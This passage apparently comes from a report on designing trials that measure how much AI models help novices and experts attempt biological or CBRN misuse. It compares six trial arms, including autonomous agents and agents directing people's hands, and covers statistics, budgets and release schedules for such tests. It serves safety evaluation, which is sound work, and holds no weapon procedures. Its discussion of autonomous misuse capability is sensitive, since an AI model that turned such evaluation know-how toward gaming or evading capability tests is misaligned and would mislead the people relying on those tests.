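|---|---|---|
| Internet only | Novice | 20% |
| Free use of AI | Novice | 50% |
| Delegate and check | Agent, but the novice can reject its work | 65% |
| Novice paired with a skilled AI user | The two people | 80% |
| Agent alone | Agent | 75% |
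| Agent directing a person's hands | Agent | – |

In the delegate-and-check arm, the novice gives the agent the goal and can then only accept the work or send it back. This arm and the agent-alone arm cover only the parts list and the program, which staff can test on a ready-made device. The last arm is mainly for the physical steps. The agent receives photos and readings, and the novice carries out its instructions without making any choices.

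With these numbers, augmentation is +30 points and synergy is −25. Telling novices to delegate recovers 15 of the 25 points, and the other 10 are lost because novices reject working programs. The skilled pairs beat the agent by 5 points, so a skilled person can still help. A trial with only the first two arms would show the 30-point gain but not that a novice could reach 65% by delegating.

Six arms make 15 possible pairs, but many of them differ in several ways at once. These seven are the most useful:

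| Arms compared | What the comparison isolates | Threat it helps assess |
|---|---|---|
| Free use and internet only | What AI adds for a novice | Assisted misuse by novices |
| Free use and agent alone | Whether the novice improves on the AI | Autonomous misuse that a two-arm trial would miss |
| Delegate and check, and free use | The effect of handing over the work | Novices who switch from assisted to autonomous misuse |
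| Delegate and check, and agent alone | What the novice's checking adds or loses | Autonomous misuse with a person approving the results |
| Skilled pair and free use | AI skill, plus a second person | Organized groups, or novices with more practice |
| Skilled pair and agent alone | Whether skilled people still add anything | Well-resourced groups |
| Agent directing hands, and free use | Who makes the decisions during physical work | An agent with human helpers |

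The skilled pair could outperform a single novice simply because two people can do more work than one. To control for this, researchers could give each pair the same total working hours as a novice working alone and allow only the novice to touch the device. Adding pairs of two novices would separate the effect of AI skill from the effect of having a partner, but would require another arm. Anthropic has already paired biologists with AI specialists, but did not include the other arms needed to tell what each partner contributed.

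*HAS-Bench* (2026) provides some precedent for varying how much a person does. It defines five levels of human participation, from a fully autonomous agent to a person who controls everything, and runs the same tasks at three of them. It omits the level with minimal human input and the level where the agent is just an assistant, on the grounds that neither reveals much about collaboration. A study of misuse would need to include both, because the first is the closest to autonomous misuse and the second is the closest to an ordinary human-uplift trial. *HAS-Bench* also relies on simulated people, and in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, simulated participants were a poor guide to real ones.

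In the arm where an agent directs a person's physical work, that person's expertise matters. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), people acted on help requests written by language models. Experts succeeded in 207 of 280 trials (73.9%) and novices in 161 of 280 (57.5%). The gap was widest when a request left out information that the novice needed. An agent might therefore do well with a trained technician and badly with a novice, even if its plan was equally good. Where money allows, researchers should test the agent with both. Projects in which AI directed trained scientists or a robotic laboratory have shown that such an arm is practical.

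### Making the arms comparable

Each arm needs the same task, model and tools. If people get a chatbot while the agent can run code, the result combines the effects of the person and the tools. This happened when RAND gave its cyberattack challenges to agents after the trial. Participants should be similar too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that AI company employees may have more technical skill than many attackers, and that participants who know each other may help each other.

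Graders shouldn't know which arm produced the work. This is easy with a temperature test but harder with a written plan, because graders may recognize an AI's style. A common template would help. Blind grading is possible on a large scale. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a three-arm randomized trial on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, in which 527 teams played the attackers and 67 experts took part. Experts graded the work blind. Uplift was below the study's threshold overall and slightly above it for radiological threats.

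Budgets are harder to match, because people and agents spend time and money at different rates. Suppose a novice is paid $28 an hour for 20 hours, or $560, and one agent run costs $20. The same money buys 28 runs. An agent that succeeds only one time in ten would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 28 independent runs. This helps an attacker only if they can tell which run worked, but a report that gives just the 10% figure would omit the effect of repeated runs. The report should state the time and money each arm used, and show how the agent's score changes with a larger budget.

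The model version should stay fixed for the whole trial, and the arms should run at the same time. If a better model comes out during the trial, researchers can test it in separate agent runs. These runs show roughly how out of date the human results are, at least for the steps an agent can do.

Participants should earn a bonus for success, since an attacker has a stronger motive than someone who earns the same hourly wage whether or not they succeed. But a bonus gives the control group a reason to use AI in secret. Zhang and colleagues limited this risk by not paying one, so a trial with bonuses needs other protections, such as laptops that block AI websites. Some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested an amnesty at the end of the trial, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay.

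Scoring each step separately shows where people fail, which can change how a result is interpreted. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyses Active Site's data on one task that began with planning on a computer and ended with work by hand. In the original scoring, 56 people in the AI group got the planning right, and 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had requested several options, including wrong ones, and according to their notebooks, only 29 used a plan that could have worked. The success rate for the manual part could therefore be as high as 41%.

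So bad advice from the AI explains more of the failure, and poor technique less, than it first seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The researchers can't know whether participants with a wrong plan would have failed at the manual work even with a correct one. A new trial could test this by giving everyone a correct plan before the manual work starts, regardless of how they did in the planning step. The agent could then take the planning step too, and its inability to do manual work wouldn't lower its score.

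Reports should include the best results as well as the average. Zhang and colleagues show the average for the top half of performers beside the average for everyone. Comparisons of the best results have to use the same fraction of each arm, such as the top tenth, because the best of 100 people will usually beat the best of five agent runs even if the two arms are equally good.

### How many people a trial needs

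Researchers choose the size of a trial by deciding which difference they want to be able to detect. They often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting that difference if it is real, and 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each arm is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

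The difference is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the required number. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. That increases the 7.85 in the formula to about 13.

| Success rates to tell apart | People per arm, 80% power | People per arm, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 17% | 103 | 170 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% | 317 | 526 |
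| 6.6% and 33% | 32 | 53 |
| 50% and 66.7% | 133 | 221 |

The first row matches the overall accuracy gain in Zhang and colleagues' study. The second row is a doubling of the success rate in Active Site's control group, an effect that Hong and colleagues had too few participants to detect reliably.

The third row is a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. Active Site's trial was large enough to detect an increase of that size. But this threshold seems too high when the harm could be catastrophic, since a model that quadrupled an attacker's chances would fall below it. A ratio is also unreliable when few people succeed. If novices without AI have a 2% chance of success, there is about a one in five chance that nobody in a group of 77 will succeed. A single success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite,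 which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has created a new ability. Also reporting the difference in percentage points would avoid this problem.

Scoring steps separately can also reduce the number of participants needed, as the last row shows. Detecting a doubling of the *odds* of success takes 133 people per arm on a step that half of people pass, but about 399 when the base rate is 6.6%. Active Site made the same point about its own results.

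With 103 people in each of the five arms that involve novices, plus 103 skilled AI users, the six-arm trial would need 618 people. Detecting the smaller difference in the second row would take about 1,900 people. The agent-alone arm needs no participants, and it can reduce the number needed in a human arm compared with it. To tell a 65% pass rate from a 75% one, two human arms would need about 326 people each. If researchers instead compare one human arm with an agent they run thousands of times, the human arm needs only about 180.

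Making seven comparisons also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, to as much as 30% if the chance is 5% for each. The usual fix is to require stronger evidence for each comparison, as *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* does. Vaccaro and colleagues object that strict corrections of this kind can hide real risks, and would report the results both with and without the corrections. Naming one or two main comparisons before the trial starts also helps.

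A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. For example, Active Site's four successes out of 77 and five out of 76 roughly rule out a gain of more than 7 percentage points on the full set of core tasks. Policymakers should decide before they see the data whether a 7-point gain would be acceptable.

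### Comparing experts with themselves

Experts are harder to study than novices because they differ so much. A recent graduate and someone who has run a laboratory for 20 years may both count as experts, and chance could put most of the experienced people in one group. A crossover design avoids this by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar task without it. Half start with AI and half without, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally.

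This can save a lot of recruiting. Suppose experts' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and AI adds 10 points. Two separate groups would need about 63 experts each, or 126 in all. The number for a crossover depends on *r*, the correlation between an expert's scores on the two tasks:

Experts in a crossover = experts in two separate groups × (1 − *r*) / 2

If *r* is 0.7, about 19 experts are enough. A company that already recruits a dozen biologists for one trial could recruit that many, though each expert has to do two tasks.

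The main danger is carryover from one task to the next. An expert who learns a useful method from the AI in the first task can use it in the second without AI, and the trial will then understate how much the AI helped. The two tasks also have to be equally hard. Researchers can randomize which task each expert does with AI, and can run the agent on both tasks as a cheap first check of their difficulty. Tasks that are equally hard for an AI may still differ greatly in difficulty for a person, so a small pilot with experts is also worthwhile.

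A crossover design works best for comparing free use of AI with the internet-only condition. It works less well for the delegate-and-check arm, because an expert who has just watched an agent solve one task may approach the next one differently.

### Which tests to run, and when

Nobody could run a six-arm trial for every new model. A practical sequence would start by running every model as an agent before release, on a fixed set of tasks with each step scored. These runs are inexpensive and take hours or days. Developers already do something similar. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow, involving harmless organisms, GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself.

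Human trials would be less frequent and would focus on the steps that agents can't do. Righetti suggests running them about every six months to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do. Aguirre and colleagues advise focusing on the bottlenecks, where a little help could lead to many more successful attacks. If agents already write a working program every time, evaluators would learn little from another trial of novices writing programs, but could learn a lot from one in which novices follow an agent's assembly instructions.

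With this order, evaluators who look only at the agent's score will miss tasks on which agents fail but assisted people succeed, which can happen when people and AI have positive synergy. Each human trial should therefore include a free-use arm and a few steps on which agents are only moderately good.

The schedule also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial brings bad news. Righetti accepts a few months of higher risk on that basis when misuse is unlikely, but notes that the argument fails for irreversible releases. A developer can't take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the human trial should come first for those models.

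Vaccaro and colleagues propose using a statistical model to predict uplift from benchmark scores between human trials. Human trials would serve as spot checks and would also be run whenever the forecast passes a set level. The idea is attractive, but there is very little data to build the model on. Their review lists nine evaluations, only five of which report an uplift ratio, and the evaluations used different tasks and participants. The agent's score on the same task would probably predict uplift better than a general benchmark, at least where people mostly succeed by passing on the AI's work.

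### Costs and objections

Active Site's trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a laboratory trial with 618 people would cost $7.7 million. Righetti reports that most costs are fixed and that giving existing participants another model is simple, so the actual cost should be lower. Benchmarks aren't always cheaper. He puts the cost of one leading biology benchmark at about $0.4 million and another at $2.9 million, and a benchmark often becomes too easy for AI systems within months.

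Safety is a bigger concern when an agent directs a person's actions than when the person decides what to do, because a novice who has agreed to follow instructions may follow a dangerous one. A trained supervisor should watch every session and be able to stop it. Researchers should count the supervisor's interventions separately, because an agent that would have injured its helper hasn't succeeded, even if a correction let the work continue.

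Researchers can't safely publish everything about a trial, because a list of the steps where AI helps most would be useful to an attacker. But publishing too little is also a problem. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that company reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week. Researchers can usually publish the arms, sample sizes, budgets and overall scores while keeping the tasks private. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes could hold the study plans and review them before data collection begins. This would also make it harder for a company to change its main measure after seeing the results.

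Grading becomes a bottleneck when there is no simple test of success. Experts can check a known procedure against a scoring guide, but they may disagree about whether a new idea would work, and they couldn't keep up with thousands of agent runs. They could grade a random sample along with the work that seems best. Another option is to use tasks with unpublished answers. In OpenAI's Bio-Probe test, which Turner also describes, a model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments. Graders can score the predictions against the actual results instead of relying on opinion, and the model can't have read the answers.

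Agents may fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. An agent that can't order a part, open a file or read a thermometer will score zero on any step that requires doing so, but a real attacker could supply the missing tool. Researchers should record whether each failure came from a wrong decision or a missing tool, then repeat the attempts that lacked a tool with staff providing it. The staff should do only what the agent asks, since a helpful suggestion would turn the agent-alone arm into an assisted one.

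The most serious objection is that success on a harmless task may not predict success on a dangerous one. Someone who can build a temperature recorder can't necessarily grow cells, let alone make a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating tasks on features such as complexity, required knowledge and materials, then testing whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones, but they haven't yet collected the data. In their worked example, which uses made-up values, a fairly similar task has an 88% chance of being a valid substitute. But the same formula gives a task with no similarity a 68% chance, so evaluators would need real measurements before they could rely on the formula.
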